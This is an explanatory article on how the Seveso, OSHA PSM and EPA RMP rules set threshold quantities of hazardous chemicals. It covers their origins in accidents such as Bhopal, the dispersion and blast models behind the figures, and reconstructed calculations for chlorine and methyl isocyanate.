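# Threshold quantities of dangerous substances in the Seveso, OSHA and EPA accident-prevention rules

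## What the three rules are and why they start from a quantity

Threshold quantities are the amounts of dangerous substances at which European and American law begins to require a site to prepare for a major accident. A regulator lists substances such as chlorine and ammonia and sets a weight for each. Any site whose stock reaches that weight must analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, train staff and plan for an emergency. The Seveso Directive applies this approach across the European Union. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, applies it through the Process Safety Management (PSM) standard, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies it through the Risk Management Program (RMP) rule.

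### The accidents and the laws that followed

In 1974 a chemical plant exploded at Flixborough in England, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin, a highly toxic compound, into the air. The European Community responded in 1982 with Directive 82/501/EEC, popularly called the Seveso Directive, which required sites handling certain chemicals to write a safety report. European lawmakers replaced the directive in 1996 and again in 2012. Member states had to write the current version, Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso III), into national law by June 2015.

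American law changed after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which a plant in India released methyl isocyanate and killed more than 2,000 people, according to the figure both OSHA and EPA later used. OSHA then looked at American producers and users of the same chemical and found a gap in its own rules, which it described in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). Its standards on toxic substances dealt mainly with routine, daily exposure, and its standards on flammable liquids and gases dealt with equipment specifications. Neither set out the precautions that prevent a large, sudden release. In August 1985 a plant at Institute, West Virginia, released aldicarb oxime and methyl chloride, injuring 135 people but killing no one. This made it much harder to think that such accidents happened only in other countries.

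After the accident at Institute, OSHA ran a trial programme of special inspections in part of the chemical industry. In its report on the programme, OSHA concluded that detailed technical specifications would not make plants safe, partly because they tend to discourage changes in technology. It recommended standards for how a company manages the whole operation, and this choice shaped the rules that followed. Management duties such as analysis, documentation, training and review take a great deal of staff time, so a regulator that imposes them has to decide which companies they should apply to.

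Congress had already used threshold quantities for a lighter duty, emergency planning. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 required EPA to publish a list of extremely hazardous substances with "threshold planning quantities", the amounts that would prompt states and localities to plan for a release. The heavier obligations came with the Clean Air Act Amendments, signed on 15 November 1990, four months after OSHA had proposed a process safety standard of its own accord. Section 304 of the Amendments required OSHA to issue such a standard and specified fourteen elements it had to contain. A new section 112(r) of the Act told EPA to list at least 100 substances, sixteen of which Congress named itself, to set a threshold quantity for each, and to regulate the sites that held more. EPA therefore had to use quantity as the trigger, and Congress left it to set the amounts.

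Serious accidents continued while the agencies were drafting their rules. The preamble to OSHA's PSM standard, published in February 1992, lists 24 deaths at a Phillips 66 plant in October 1989, 17 at an Arco plant in July 1990 and eight at an IMC plant in May 1991. EPA issued its rule in two stages, the list of substances and thresholds in January 1994 and the duties of covered sites in June 1996. It has since amended the duties repeatedly, most recently in 2024. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes to rescind or modify many of the 2024 additions but leaves the threshold quantities unchanged.

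### Whom the rules protect, and how many sites they cover

OSHA enforces the PSM standard, which protects employees. EPA enforces the RMP rule, which protects the public and the environment outside the site, although states with approved programmes can take over enforcement. Seveso protects both people and the environment. National authorities inspect the sites and can penalise operators, and each member state reports to the European Commission every four years.

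The division of labour between OSHA and EPA had some effect on the American thresholds. EPA first proposed lower thresholds than OSHA's for fifteen substances. Several companies and trade groups objected that OSHA's should be the lower ones, since a leak threatens a worker beside the vessel more immediately than a neighbour. EPA declined to copy OSHA's figures because the Clean Air Act required it to explain its thresholds by factors that OSHA had not needed to consider. But it widened the range of its thresholds, and in the final rule they were equal to or higher than OSHA's for every shared substance except methyl chloride.

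The European Commission, in *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), counted 11,059 Seveso sites in the 27 member states in 2022, up from 10,836 in the same countries in 2018. (The Commission gives the increase as 168, though its totals differ by 223.) Germany has about a third of the sites. Power generation, supply and distribution accounts for 15% of the total, fuel storage for 11%, and wholesale and retail for 9%, so many of the sites are not chemical plants in the ordinary sense.

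The American rules also cover a wide mix of facilities. About 11,500 fall under the RMP rule, according to EPA's fact sheet *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention*, last updated in March 2026. They include farm suppliers, water treatment works, food manufacturers and chemical warehouses as well as refineries. The count is fairly reliable because every covered facility has to file a plan with EPA.

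The number of PSM sites is much less certain. OSHA estimates it when it asks permission to keep collecting paperwork. *Standard for Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (2023) put the number at 9,049 establishments, down from 9,787. *Standard on Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (2025) gave 11,329, but this is a count of the establishments in EPA's RMP database, so it does not show an increase in PSM sites. The two rules have different lists and exemptions, so the older figure of roughly 9,000 is probably the better guide. Many sites come under both rules, so the American totals cannot simply be added.

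### Four terms

A *threshold quantity* is the amount of a listed substance that determines whether a US rule applies. The PSM standard applies to holdings at or above that amount, and the RMP rule applies only to holdings above it. The Seveso equivalent is a *qualifying quantity*, measured in tonnes. Each substance has two, a smaller one for "lower-tier" sites and a larger one for "upper-tier" sites, which have more duties. In the US rules, a *process* is a vessel, or a group of connected or nearby vessels, that a single release could involve. In Seveso, an *establishment* is the whole location under one operator's control.

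The last two terms determine which quantities an inspector adds together. Under Seveso the total covers the whole site, while under the American rules it covers one process at a time. Two well-separated tanks on the same site may therefore be counted separately in Houston, even though they would be counted together in Rotterdam.

EPA's thresholds for toxic substances, set in *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994), range from 500 to 20,000 pounds (about 230 to 9,070 kilograms). The threshold for every listed flammable substance is 10,000 pounds.

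### Why the trigger is a quantity

A tank cannot release more chlorine than it contains, so the amount on site limits how much can escape in any accident, including one with a cause nobody foresaw. EPA therefore applies its threshold to the largest total quantity in a process at any one time, and it groups vessels according to whether a single accident could involve them together. For example, a site whose stock peaks for one week a year has to count the quantity it holds that week.

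The ceiling applies to the listed substance, which is not quite the same as a ceiling on harm, because chemicals can react. A site's inventory is therefore only an indirect guide to what an accident might release. EPA noted that mixing an acid with water can generate enough heat to form an acid vapour or mist, and that the Bhopal accident involved a reaction between methyl isocyanate and water.

Quantity is also easy to check before any accident, because an operator and an inspector can look at the same tank capacities and delivery records and should reach the same answer. Estimating the probability that a valve will fail takes expert judgement, and the people best placed to make that estimate work for the company that would have to pay for a high one. It would also be circular to make a site do a full hazard analysis to find out whether it must do one.

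A threshold also spares small users, such as a workshop with a few cylinders, the burden of compliance. OSHA estimated in 2023 that collecting and recording information alone took the 9,049 establishments 2.3 million hours, or about 257 hours each. EPA chose its lowest threshold, 500 pounds, as representative of a drum-sized container, and its highest, 20,000 pounds, as a typical handling quantity that would still protect the public.

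However, a review of emergency systems that EPA completed for Congress in 1988 indicated that smaller operations were less aware of their risks than larger ones. A quantity trigger therefore tends to exempt the firms that know least about what they are holding. This is defensible if a small stock can do only limited damage. The whole approach depends on the assumption that, for a given substance, the severity of an accident rises with the quantity held.

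The assumption is physically reasonable. More explosive makes a stronger blast at a given distance, and EPA said that detonating 5,000 pounds, its original threshold for explosives, could produce a pressure wave of 3 pounds per square inch 100 metres away. But equal quantities of different substances are not equally dangerous, so each toxic chemical needs its own threshold, and the agencies had to find ways of ranking the chemicals. The assumption also doesn't identify a quantity at which danger begins. The same chemical can have one threshold under the 1986 planning law and another under the RMP rule, and some commenters on EPA's proposal wanted the planning quantities used for both to avoid confusion. EPA answered, with reasonable caution, that the more onerous requirements apply when "greater, and presumably more dangerous, quantities are present". A threshold therefore reflects how demanding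 the resulting duty is as well as the properties of the chemical, and a regulator who wanted to impose a lighter duty could sensibly choose a lower number.

### What a quantity leaves out

Two sites with identical tanks have the same threshold status, even if one is in a desert and the other is beside a school, or one has modern safety equipment and the other has old, rusty equipment. Several commenters asked EPA to adjust the thresholds for population density, sensitive ecosystems, safety devices, operating experience and handling conditions. EPA agreed that such factors could change the likelihood or effects of a release, but it refused for three reasons. Chlorine and ammonia have so many uses that the agency would have had to consider an endless series of cases. A chemical's intrinsic hazard remains even when someone uses it in an unusual way. EPA also saw no feasible method that would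 work uniformly across the country.

The explosives industry raised a related objection. More than 100 commenters, mostly distributors and users, argued that several federal agencies already regulated explosives and that the industry's safety record showed the system worked. EPA replied that other regulations do not change the properties of a substance, and that credit for them belonged in the duties, which it had not yet written.

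EPA's reply was, in effect, that substance and quantity decide which sites the rule covers, while local circumstances help decide how much those sites must do. The 1996 programme rule partly follows this plan. Its lightest duties apply to processes with no recent accident that had off-site consequences and no schools, hospitals or other public places within reach of a worst-case release. Local circumstances can therefore reduce the duties of a remote site above the threshold, but they cannot bring a badly run site just below it under the rule, even in the middle of a town.

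In the American system, likelihood matters earlier, in the choice of substances. EPA listed toxic chemicals partly by how readily they evaporate, because a volatile liquid is more likely to become airborne after a spill, and it also considered each chemical's accident history. Both factors concern the chemical in general, and neither the list nor the thresholds depend on how likely an accident is at a given plant.

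### The general duty clauses

EPA acknowledged in 1994 that its threshold quantities "may not always represent a level below which no hazard exists", and that smaller amounts could still endanger a community in certain circumstances. Congress had provided for this with the general duty clause in section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act, which imposes a duty to prevent accidents whatever the quantity on site. Anyone who produces, processes, handles or stores an extremely hazardous substance must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimise the consequences if a release occurs. The clause covers the listed substances and "any other extremely hazardous substance".

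Sulphuric acid is an example of how the clause works. EPA proposed to list it because of its toxicity, its production volume and a number of reported accidents. Commenters pointed out that some of those accidents had involved oleum, a fuming mixture of sulphuric acid and sulphur trioxide. EPA could not establish that sulphuric acid itself had caused an airborne release with off-site effects, so it listed only oleum. A plant with a large tank of sulphuric acid therefore has no threshold to monitor and no plan to file for it, but EPA stated that the general duty still applies.

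Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious injury. Congress modelled the duty in the Clean Air Act on this older clause. Before 1992, OSHA relied mainly on the clause to act against chemical disasters that its specific standards did not address. OSHA described this as difficult because it had to turn to national consensus standards and the industry's own standards to support a citation.

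The Clean Air Act version has a similar weakness. A Senate committee report explained that a substance is presumed to have been extremely hazardous if its release causes death or serious injury through toxicity, fire or explosion. That helps a prosecutor after an accident, but it is less useful to a small warehouse owner who wants to know beforehand whether he has any legal duties. A threshold quantity lets him find out by checking his stock records.

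## How OSHA calculated its threshold quantities

Appendix A of OSHA's PSM standard lists toxic and reactive chemicals with a threshold quantity for each. For example, the standard covers any process that holds at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine (about 680 kilograms). According to the 1992 preamble, OSHA took the chemicals from lists that other bodies had published, calculated quantities in much the same way as the state of Delaware, and rounded the results. Flammable liquids and gases share a single threshold of 10,000 pounds, which OSHA adapted from an oil industry guideline.

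### The source lists

OSHA drew Appendix A from nine sources, including accident-prevention laws in New Jersey and Delaware, a World Bank manual, the original Seveso Directive, EPA's emergency planning list and the hazard data of the National Fire Protection Association. Every chemical in the appendix was in at least one of these sources, and most were in several. Among reactive chemicals, OSHA chose those with the association's two highest ratings, 3 and 4, which mark substances that can detonate or decompose explosively. It did not adopt all of the more than 300 entries on EPA's planning list because it thought some of them could not cause a catastrophe for employees.

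OSHA argued that it was reasonable to defer to lists that had already withstood public scrutiny, but this tied it to other agencies' judgements. When commenters pointed out that EPA had deleted dimethyl sulphide, isopropyl formate and methyl disulphide from its list after re-examining the data, OSHA deleted them too. The American Paper Institute, a trade group, said that the list-based approach might make the rule "both over and under inclusive", but admitted that it had no better approach to offer.

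### Reactive chemicals and blast

For a reactive chemical, OSHA calculated the amount whose explosion would produce an overpressure of 2.3 pounds per square inch (psi) at a distance of 100 metres, on a flat surface facing the blast. Overpressure is the rise in air pressure as a blast wave passes. Delaware uses the same pressure and distance, and the Delaware Administrative Code's *Accidental Release Prevention Regulation* describes 2.3 psi as the overpressure necessary to rupture an eardrum. (This regulation replaced the 1989 one that was in force while OSHA was drafting, so its figures may differ in places from those OSHA saw.)

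Delaware's regulation includes a formula for the distance a given pressure reaches:

D = K × W^(1/3)

W is the weight of TNT, and K is 24 for 2.3 psi. If D is in feet and W in pounds, 100 metres is 328 feet and W is (328/24)³, or about 2,550 pounds. Delaware lists 2,600 pounds for TNT. It takes more of a less energetic substance to produce the same blast, so the figures are 4,400 pounds for cumene hydroperoxide, an industrial peroxide, and 12,000 pounds for perchloric acid.

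The reach of a blast grows slowly with quantity because of the cube root. According to Delaware's tables, ten times the threshold of an explosive extends the 2.3 psi circle from 100 metres to 213, while ten times the threshold of a toxic gas extends the danger zone to 347 metres. A site that exceeds its threshold tenfold is therefore a greater threat to its neighbours if it holds a toxic gas than if it holds an explosive.

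### Toxic chemicals and the drifting cloud

A toxic gas can do harm a long way downwind, so OSHA needed a model of how a cloud thins out as it travels. It used a Gaussian dispersion model, in the version that the meteorologist Bruce Turner had described. In this model the wind carries a steady stream of gas away from the leak while turbulence spreads it sideways and upwards. The concentration is highest along the centre line and falls away on either side in a bell curve. For a leak at ground level, the ground-level concentration on the centre line is:

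C = Q / (π u σy σz)

Q is the rate of release and u is the wind speed. The terms σy and σz measure how far the cloud has spread across the wind and upwards, and both increase with distance. To find a threshold, a regulator chooses a distance and a harmful concentration, then solves for Q.

OSHA and Delaware both assumed a wind speed of 4.3 metres per second and "D" stability, the neutral class on a scale from A (very turbulent) to F (very stable). Both used urban dispersion coefficients, which reflect the way buildings stir the air. They assumed that the release lasts for one hour at a constant rate, at ground level and at the temperature of the surroundings. They also assumed that all of the chemical escapes as gas or vapour, with no liquid pools, and that nothing in the plant's design holds it back. The gas is assumed to be neutrally buoyant, so it neither rises nor sinks.

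The one-hour assumption converts a rate into a stock. Delaware states its toxic thresholds in pounds per hour, whereas OSHA's are simply pounds.

OSHA then rounded its results, usually up, and set no threshold below 100 pounds. It wanted a simple rule to apply, and it noted that its other standards covered smaller quantities of toxic materials. The second reason is weak because those standards dealt mainly with routine exposure, not sudden releases. The 100-pound minimum matters most for the most toxic chemicals. Delaware's figures go as low as 10 pounds per hour.

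OSHA's description of the model did not give the distance or the harmful concentration it had used for toxic chemicals. Delaware's toxic thresholds are based on a distance of 100 metres. The Delaware Code's *Extremely Hazardous Substances Risk Management Act* defines a threshold as the amount sufficient to cause a "catastrophic event", which may kill or permanently disable someone beyond the site boundary after a single short exposure. OSHA probably used 100 metres too, since it used that distance for blasts and said that the vast majority of its toxic thresholds equalled Delaware's or were somewhat greater because of rounding.

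### Chlorine as a worked example

The following calculation is a reconstruction, not OSHA's own. It uses the meteorologist Gary Briggs's urban formulas for D stability. The starting limit is 30 parts per million (ppm), the original "immediately dangerous to life or health" (IDLH) value for chlorine set by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The conversion from ppm to weight comes from NIOSH's reference sheet *Chlorine*.

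1. At x = 100 metres, σy = 0.16x/√(1 + 0.0004x) = 15.7 metres, and σz = 0.14x/√(1 + 0.0003x) = 13.8 metres.
2. π u σy σz is then about 2,920 cubic metres per second.
3. One ppm of chlorine is 2.90 milligrams per cubic metre, so 30 ppm is 0.087 grams per cubic metre.
4. Q = 0.087 × 2,920, or about 254 grams per second. Over an hour this comes to 915 kilograms, or roughly 2,000 pounds.

The result is proportional to the limit. In a 1995 letter to OSHA, the equipment maker Willson Safety Products gave the earlier IDLH as 25 ppm, which yields about 1,700 pounds. Neither result matches the listed 1,500 pounds.

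Delaware's figure for chlorine is 1,300 pounds per hour, which the equation gives if the limit is about 19 ppm. Rounding 1,300 up to a convenient number could easily give 1,500. The most likely explanation is therefore that OSHA began with Delaware's figure, or one very close to it, and did not use the IDLH. A limit of 19 ppm is medically plausible. NIOSH's *Chlorine* (1994) cites one handbook that describes 14 to 21 ppm as dangerous within 30 to 60 minutes, and another source that reports 34 to 51 ppm as lethal in 1 to 1.5 hours.

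In the same document, NIOSH cut the IDLH for chlorine to 10 ppm, based on these and other human data. With that limit, the calculation gives about 670 pounds, less than half the figure in Appendix A. But the standard does not link the threshold to the IDLH, so new toxicity data do not automatically change the threshold.

The assumptions about the weather and surroundings affect the result even more than the choice of limit. If 1,500 pounds of chlorine escaped over an hour, the urban formulas would give a concentration of about 22 ppm at 100 metres. Briggs's formulas for open country would give about 108 ppm, well above the level that NIOSH cites as lethal. Many chlorine users, such as rural water works, are not surrounded by buildings.

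Assuming a steady one-hour release also considerably understates the danger of a faster one. If the same quantity escaped in ten minutes, the concentration would be six times as high for a sixth of the time. But the exponent NIOSH used to convert lethal concentrations between exposure times implies that people can survive for ten minutes only about 1.7 times the concentration they can survive for an hour.

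Chlorine is also about two and a half times as dense as air, rather than neutrally buoyant, so a cloud of it tends to stay near the ground and mix slowly with the air above. This would raise the concentration that people breathe, although a dense cloud also spreads sideways as it sinks, which lowers the concentration along its centre. Delaware now requires companies to account for gas density when they model a worst-case release.

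Some of OSHA's assumptions err in the other direction. Few accidents empty a vessel completely, and chlorine, which companies ship as a liquefied gas, may not all evaporate at once. But employees are often much closer than 100 metres, and in this model halving the distance roughly quadruples the concentration. The 1,500-pound figure is best understood as an order-of-magnitude estimate, since equally defensible assumptions could have produced a threshold several times lower.

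### What changed after the public comments

OSHA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Covering Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1990) invited comments on the draft standard, and OSHA changed several thresholds before issuing the final version.

| Chemical | Proposed (pounds) | Final (pounds) | OSHA's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anhydrous ammonia | 5,000 | 10,000 | To reflect its hazards better |
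| Ammonia solutions | 10,000 | 15,000 | Water makes them less flammable and less harmful |
| Propargyl bromide | 7,500 | 100 | Toxicity, not reactivity |
| Tetramethyl lead | 7,500 | 1,000 | Toxicity |
| Peracetic acid (over 60%) | 5,000 | 1,000 | Toxicity |
| Allylamine | 1,500 | 1,000 | Toxicity |

OSHA cut propargyl bromide's threshold from a proposed 7,500 pounds to a final 100 pounds. Judging by Delaware's tables, it probably did so by calculating the toxic hazard instead of the explosion hazard. Delaware lists the chemical as an explosive at 6,100 pounds and as a toxic substance at 10 pounds per hour. OSHA's proposed figure looks like the explosive value rounded up, and its final figure looks like the toxic value raised to the 100-pound minimum.

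Doubling the threshold for ammonia affected far more businesses, since ammonia is a common fertiliser and refrigerant. OSHA explained the change in a single clause and gave no new calculation.

Several participants wanted OSHA to publish a fuller technical basis for the list and its quantities. Organization Resources Counselors (ORC), an industry group, proposed a formula and calculated some thresholds with it. The formula gave 200 pounds for acrylyl chloride, compared with OSHA's 250, and 450 pounds for arsine, a highly toxic gas, compared with OSHA's 100. OSHA called the approach interesting, said that its own was "also correct", and kept its figures. Both figures for arsine could probably be correct only if a threshold is partly a matter of convention.

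### The 10,000-pound figure for flammables

The sharpest dispute was over flammable liquids and gases. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, had a recommended practice for sites where a "credible" failure could release more than 5 US tons (10,000 pounds) of gas or vapour within minutes. OSHA used the same number but applied it to the quantity on site, whether or not all of it would vaporise.

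OSHA objected to the API's version on practical grounds. The amount of vapour formed depends on temperature, pressure and the rate of release, and the API had not defined a credible failure, so the rule might cover the same substance in some conditions and not in others. OSHA preferred to assume that the whole five tons could turn to vapour.

The API was willing to drop the credible scenarios, but it still wanted to count only the part of a liquid that would vaporise under worst-case conditions, which engineers can estimate with a routine calculation. Only a small part of a crude oil spill vaporises immediately, it argued, so 10,000 pounds of crude is much less likely to cause a vapour explosion than 10,000 pounds of a light hydrocarbon such as propane. BP America also thought the vapour test more appropriate, but it supported OSHA's version because it recognised that the vapour test would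 be difficult to enforce.

OSHA replied that "worst case release conditions" was another undefined term, and that the API's practice did not directly address the danger of fire to employees. The second objection is stronger, because a liquid that does not vaporise at once can still burn. According to the API's own document, vapour clouds had also exploded after releases as small as 1 ton, although most such explosions had involved more than 5 tons. The crude oil example is sound, however, if the concern is limited to explosions, as the API's was. OSHA partly accommodated it by separately exempting liquids stored below their boiling point without refrigeration.

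OSHA's single figure is easier to administer, but it also does not account for large differences between flammable substances. A pound of hydrogen, for example, can do much more damage than a pound of most other fuels. Delaware uses properties such as boiling point and heat of combustion to calculate a separate release rate for each substance, which is meant to be the rate that would cause second-degree burns at 100 metres. The results include 300 pounds per minute for hydrogen, 2,700 for propane and 6,700 for ammonia.

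### Revisions since 1992

OSHA has amended the standard since 1992, but it appears not to have changed the quantities in Appendix A. The definition of a flammable substance has become more specific. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002) referred to a "flammable liquid or gas", while the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2025) refers to Category 1 flammable gases and to liquids with a flashpoint below 100°F (37.8°C). In July 2016 OSHA issued a memorandum on the concentrations at which the standard covers Appendix A chemicals. Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace regulator, appends the memorandum to its inspection directive.

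Some participants in the original rulemaking warned that, without a published technical basis, OSHA would find it difficult to add chemicals later. The 1990 proposal had included a formula, the Substance Hazard Index, for covering newly developed chemicals. In the final preamble, OSHA said only that it could consider a way of adding chemicals when the need arose. OSHA has since put a revision of the standard on its regulatory agenda, but J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reported that the agency moved the project to "long-term actions" in September 2025. The project was still in that category in the 2026 agenda summarised by the law firm Orr & Reno, so OSHA does not expect to take new action on it within twelve months.

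## How EPA ranked toxicity and volatility

To set its thresholds for toxic chemicals, EPA ranked the chemicals by danger, divided them into groups and chose a weight for each group. OSHA instead relied on a quantity calculated separately for each chemical. EPA devised its method in 1986 to set planning quantities, the amounts at which a site must notify state emergency planners, and took the same approach to the RMP thresholds in 1994. Toxicity data and an evaporation formula largely determine the ranking. The weights are mostly the sizes of common containers and loads.

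### The four options in 1986

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act gave EPA thirty days to set planning quantities for 402 extremely hazardous substances. If EPA did nothing, the law would set the quantity at two pounds for each. EPA's *Emergency Planning and Community Right to Know Programs* (1986) described four options: calculate the amount of each chemical that would cause serious harm at a fixed distance, rank the chemicals by toxicity and by how easily they spread through the air, rank them by toxicity alone, or accept the two-pound default.

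EPA tried calculating specific quantities, an approach close to the one OSHA used later. It assumed that the nearest residents were 100 metres from the leak. An informal survey in the Kanawha Valley in West Virginia had found houses as little as 25 feet from storage vessels, but the dispersion models had limitations at distances below 100 metres. The results ranged from under a pound for some extremely toxic gases to millions of pounds for liquids that barely evaporate. For a gas, the result could change by several orders of magnitude with the storage pressure, the size of the hole, and the density and speed of the escaping gas. EPA concluded that the method's "apparent rigor" was misleading.

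EPA kept the toxicity and evaporation estimates but used them only to compare chemicals with one another. This is a sensible use of a weak model, because an error in the assumed wind or distance affects all the chemicals in much the same way and so distorts a ranking less than a prediction. Ranking by toxicity alone would have been simpler, but it would have given a toxic liquid that stays in a puddle the same priority as an equally toxic gas. The two-pound default had the same fault, and EPA expected it to overwhelm local planners with notifications.

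### The level of concern

EPA measured toxicity by a "level of concern", the highest concentration in air that would not cause serious, irreversible harm to the general public after a short exposure. Nobody had yet established such limits for the public, so EPA used the IDLH instead, the highest concentration from which a healthy worker could escape within 30 minutes without irreversible effects. NIOSH first developed these values in the mid-1970s as criteria for selecting respirators, according to its *Documentation for Immediately Dangerous To Life or Health Concentrations (IDLHs)* (1994).

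EPA admitted that the substitute was imperfect. The IDLH took no account of children, elderly people or the sick, and a real exposure might last longer than 30 minutes. Published values also existed for only 92 of the 402 chemicals. For the rest, EPA estimated a level of concern from experiments on animals:

- one tenth of the LC50, the concentration in air that kills half the test animals
- the lowest concentration in air known to have killed any test animal
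- one hundredth of the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals when they swallow it or absorb it through the skin
- one tenth of the lowest dose known to have killed any animal

More than three quarters of the levels of concern were therefore estimates of this kind. EPA's *Extremely Hazardous Substances* (1996) later described the level of concern as one tenth of the IDLH, or of an equivalent value, but dividing every figure by ten would not change the chemicals' ranking.

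### The volatility factor

The ranking index is the level of concern divided by a factor V, which represents how readily the chemical becomes airborne:

Index = level of concern / V

A low index means a more dangerous chemical. EPA set V at 1 for gases and for solids in powder form, on the assumption that all of the material could end up in the air. For liquids it began with a standard equation for evaporation into still air:

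G = 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ × M K A P / (R T)

G is the evaporation rate in pounds per minute, M the molecular weight, A the area of the pool in square centimetres, P the vapour pressure in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), R the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. K describes how quickly vapour moves away from the surface. EPA simplified the equation in three steps.

1. It estimated K by comparison with water, as 0.83 × (18/M)^0.33.
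2. It assumed a pool one centimetre deep with the density of water, so that each pound spilled covers 454 square centimetres.
3. It assumed that the liquid is at its boiling point, where the vapour pressure equals normal atmospheric pressure, 760 mm Hg.

Dividing by the quantity spilled then gives

V = 1.6 × M^0.67 / (T + 273)

where T is now the boiling point in degrees Celsius. V is the fraction of the spill that evaporates each minute.

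Volatility normally means a chemical's tendency to evaporate at everyday temperatures, but the third step compares each liquid at its own boiling point, where all liquids evaporate fast. As a result, V mainly separates liquids from gases and does little to separate volatile liquids from involatile ones. Toluene diisocyanate, a raw material for polyurethane foam, hardly evaporates at room temperature and boils at about 250°C. Its V is about 0.10, slightly higher than the 0.08 for methyl isocyanate, which boils on a hot day. EPA assumed liquids would be at their boiling points because accidents often involve heat from fires or runaway reactions, and it did not expect other conditions to change the ranking greatly.

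Even that comparison is uneven, because the figure for a gas is the share that could ever become airborne, whereas the figure for a liquid is the share that evaporates in the first minute of a spill. At a V of 0.08, the whole pool would evaporate in about 13 minutes, soon enough to affect people downwind.

### From the index to pounds

EPA divided the 1986 index into ranges, each ten times as wide as the one before, and gave each range a planning quantity.

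| Index | Planning quantity (pounds) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 500 |
| 1 to 10 | 1,000 |
| Above 10 | 10,000 |

These particular weights came from outside the index. Two pounds was the default Congress had written into the law. EPA chose 10,000 pounds so that any site with a tank wagon or truckload of a listed chemical would have to notify the state, and it based the quantities in between on standard container sizes. It warned that there was "no precision associated with the numbers" and that nobody should read them as safe levels.

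EPA also reviewed each chemical and changed the quantity the index had given for thirty of them because of other toxicity data, chemical reactivity or the way industry handles them. The index had put the nerve agents sarin and tabun in the 100-pound group, for example, and EPA moved them to two pounds. Nickel carbonyl, a very toxic liquid, had such a low index that EPA required sites to report any amount.

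### The seven bands of 1994

For the RMP rule, EPA again ranked its toxic chemicals by toxicity and volatility and gave chemicals with similar scores the same threshold. The new scale had seven bands.

| Threshold (pounds) | Toxic chemicals in the band | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | Phosgene, hydrogen selenide |
| 1,000 | 6 | Fluorine, arsine, hydrogen fluoride |
| 2,500 | 6 | Chlorine, hydrocyanic acid |
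| 5,000 | 13 | Acrolein, sulphur dioxide |
| 10,000 | 25 | Anhydrous ammonia, bromine, methyl isocyanate |
| 15,000 | 15 | Formaldehyde solution, hydrazine |
| 20,000 | 10 | Chloroform, acrylonitrile |

The threshold for the most dangerous chemicals was now 500 pounds, 250 times the two pounds set in 1986, while the highest threshold had only doubled. The heavier duties under the RMP rule explain why the thresholds should be higher, but not by how much. The preamble lists the seven threshold quantities but not the index values that separate them.

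The order also differed slightly. Nickel carbonyl, which ranked as the most dangerous chemical in 1986, has a threshold of 1,000 pounds, twice that of phosgene. EPA did not explain why in the preamble. It may have had new data, or decided that other factors mattered more.

Chlorine and acrolein show how much the volatility factor, V, can change a substance's index. Chlorine is a gas, so its V is 1. With the original IDLH of 30 ppm, its level of concern is 0.087 grams per cubic metre and its index is 0.087. (EPA's 1986 notice does not state a unit for the index, but the choice of unit does not affect the order. Grams per cubic metre are the same as the milligrams per litre in the notice's toxicity criteria.) Acrolein, a highly irritating liquid used to make other chemicals and to kill weeds in irrigation canals, has a molecular weight of 56 and boils at about 53°C, so its V is about 0.073.

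Acrolein therefore ranks as less dangerous than chlorine as long as its level of concern is above 0.087 × 0.073, or 0.0063 grams per cubic metre (about 2.8 ppm). Even if acrolein were as harmful as chlorine at one tenth of the concentration, EPA would still give it the higher threshold. EPA's thresholds are 5,000 pounds for acrolein and 2,500 for chlorine. OSHA, whose model assumed that both chemicals escape entirely as vapour, ranked them in the opposite order, with thresholds of 150 pounds for acrolein and 1,500 for chlorine.

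### Why the Bhopal chemical has a high threshold

OSHA's threshold for methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, is 250 pounds. EPA's is 10,000 pounds, which is forty times OSHA's and four times EPA's threshold for chlorine. A plant with 9,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate is far above OSHA's threshold but outside the RMP rule, although the general duty clause still applies. The National Academies' *Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Selected Airborne Chemicals* (2003) puts the Bhopal release at an estimated 30 tons, or at least 60,000 pounds.

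One possible explanation is that EPA used a poor toxicity value. According to NIOSH's *Methyl isocyanate*, the original IDLH for the chemical was 20 ppm. NIOSH based it on a report that 21 ppm had killed half of a group of rats in two hours. A worker could thus supposedly escape without lasting harm from almost the same concentration that killed half the rats, though the rats were exposed for longer.

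The physical data in NIOSH's reference sheet, also called *Methyl isocyanate*, make it possible to reconstruct the index.

1. The chemical has a molecular weight of 57.1 and boils at about 39°C, so V = 1.6 × 57.1^0.67 / 312 = 0.077.
2. One ppm is 2.34 milligrams per cubic metre, so 20 ppm is 0.047 grams per cubic metre.
3. The index is 0.047 / 0.077, or about 0.61.

This is seven times chlorine's index, so EPA's method ranked methyl isocyanate as much less dangerous than chlorine. The bands are consistent with that ranking. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows what caused it.

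| Assumptions for methyl isocyanate | Index | Compared with chlorine (0.087) |
|---|---|---|
| Original IDLH, 20 ppm | 0.61 | Much less dangerous |
| Revised IDLH, 3 ppm | 0.091 | About the same |
| One tenth of the rat LC50, 2.1 ppm | 0.064 | More dangerous |
| Original IDLH, but treated as a gas (V = 1) | 0.047 | More dangerous |

The old IDLH is clearly part of the explanation. NIOSH later lowered it to 3 ppm because volunteers had suffered eye irritation at 2 ppm and found 21 ppm unbearable, according to its revised entry on *Methyl isocyanate*. One of the two sources for the human data was the 1964 study that had also supplied the rat figure, so that evidence was thirty years old when NIOSH acted on it. NIOSH published its documentation in May 1994, four months after EPA's list.

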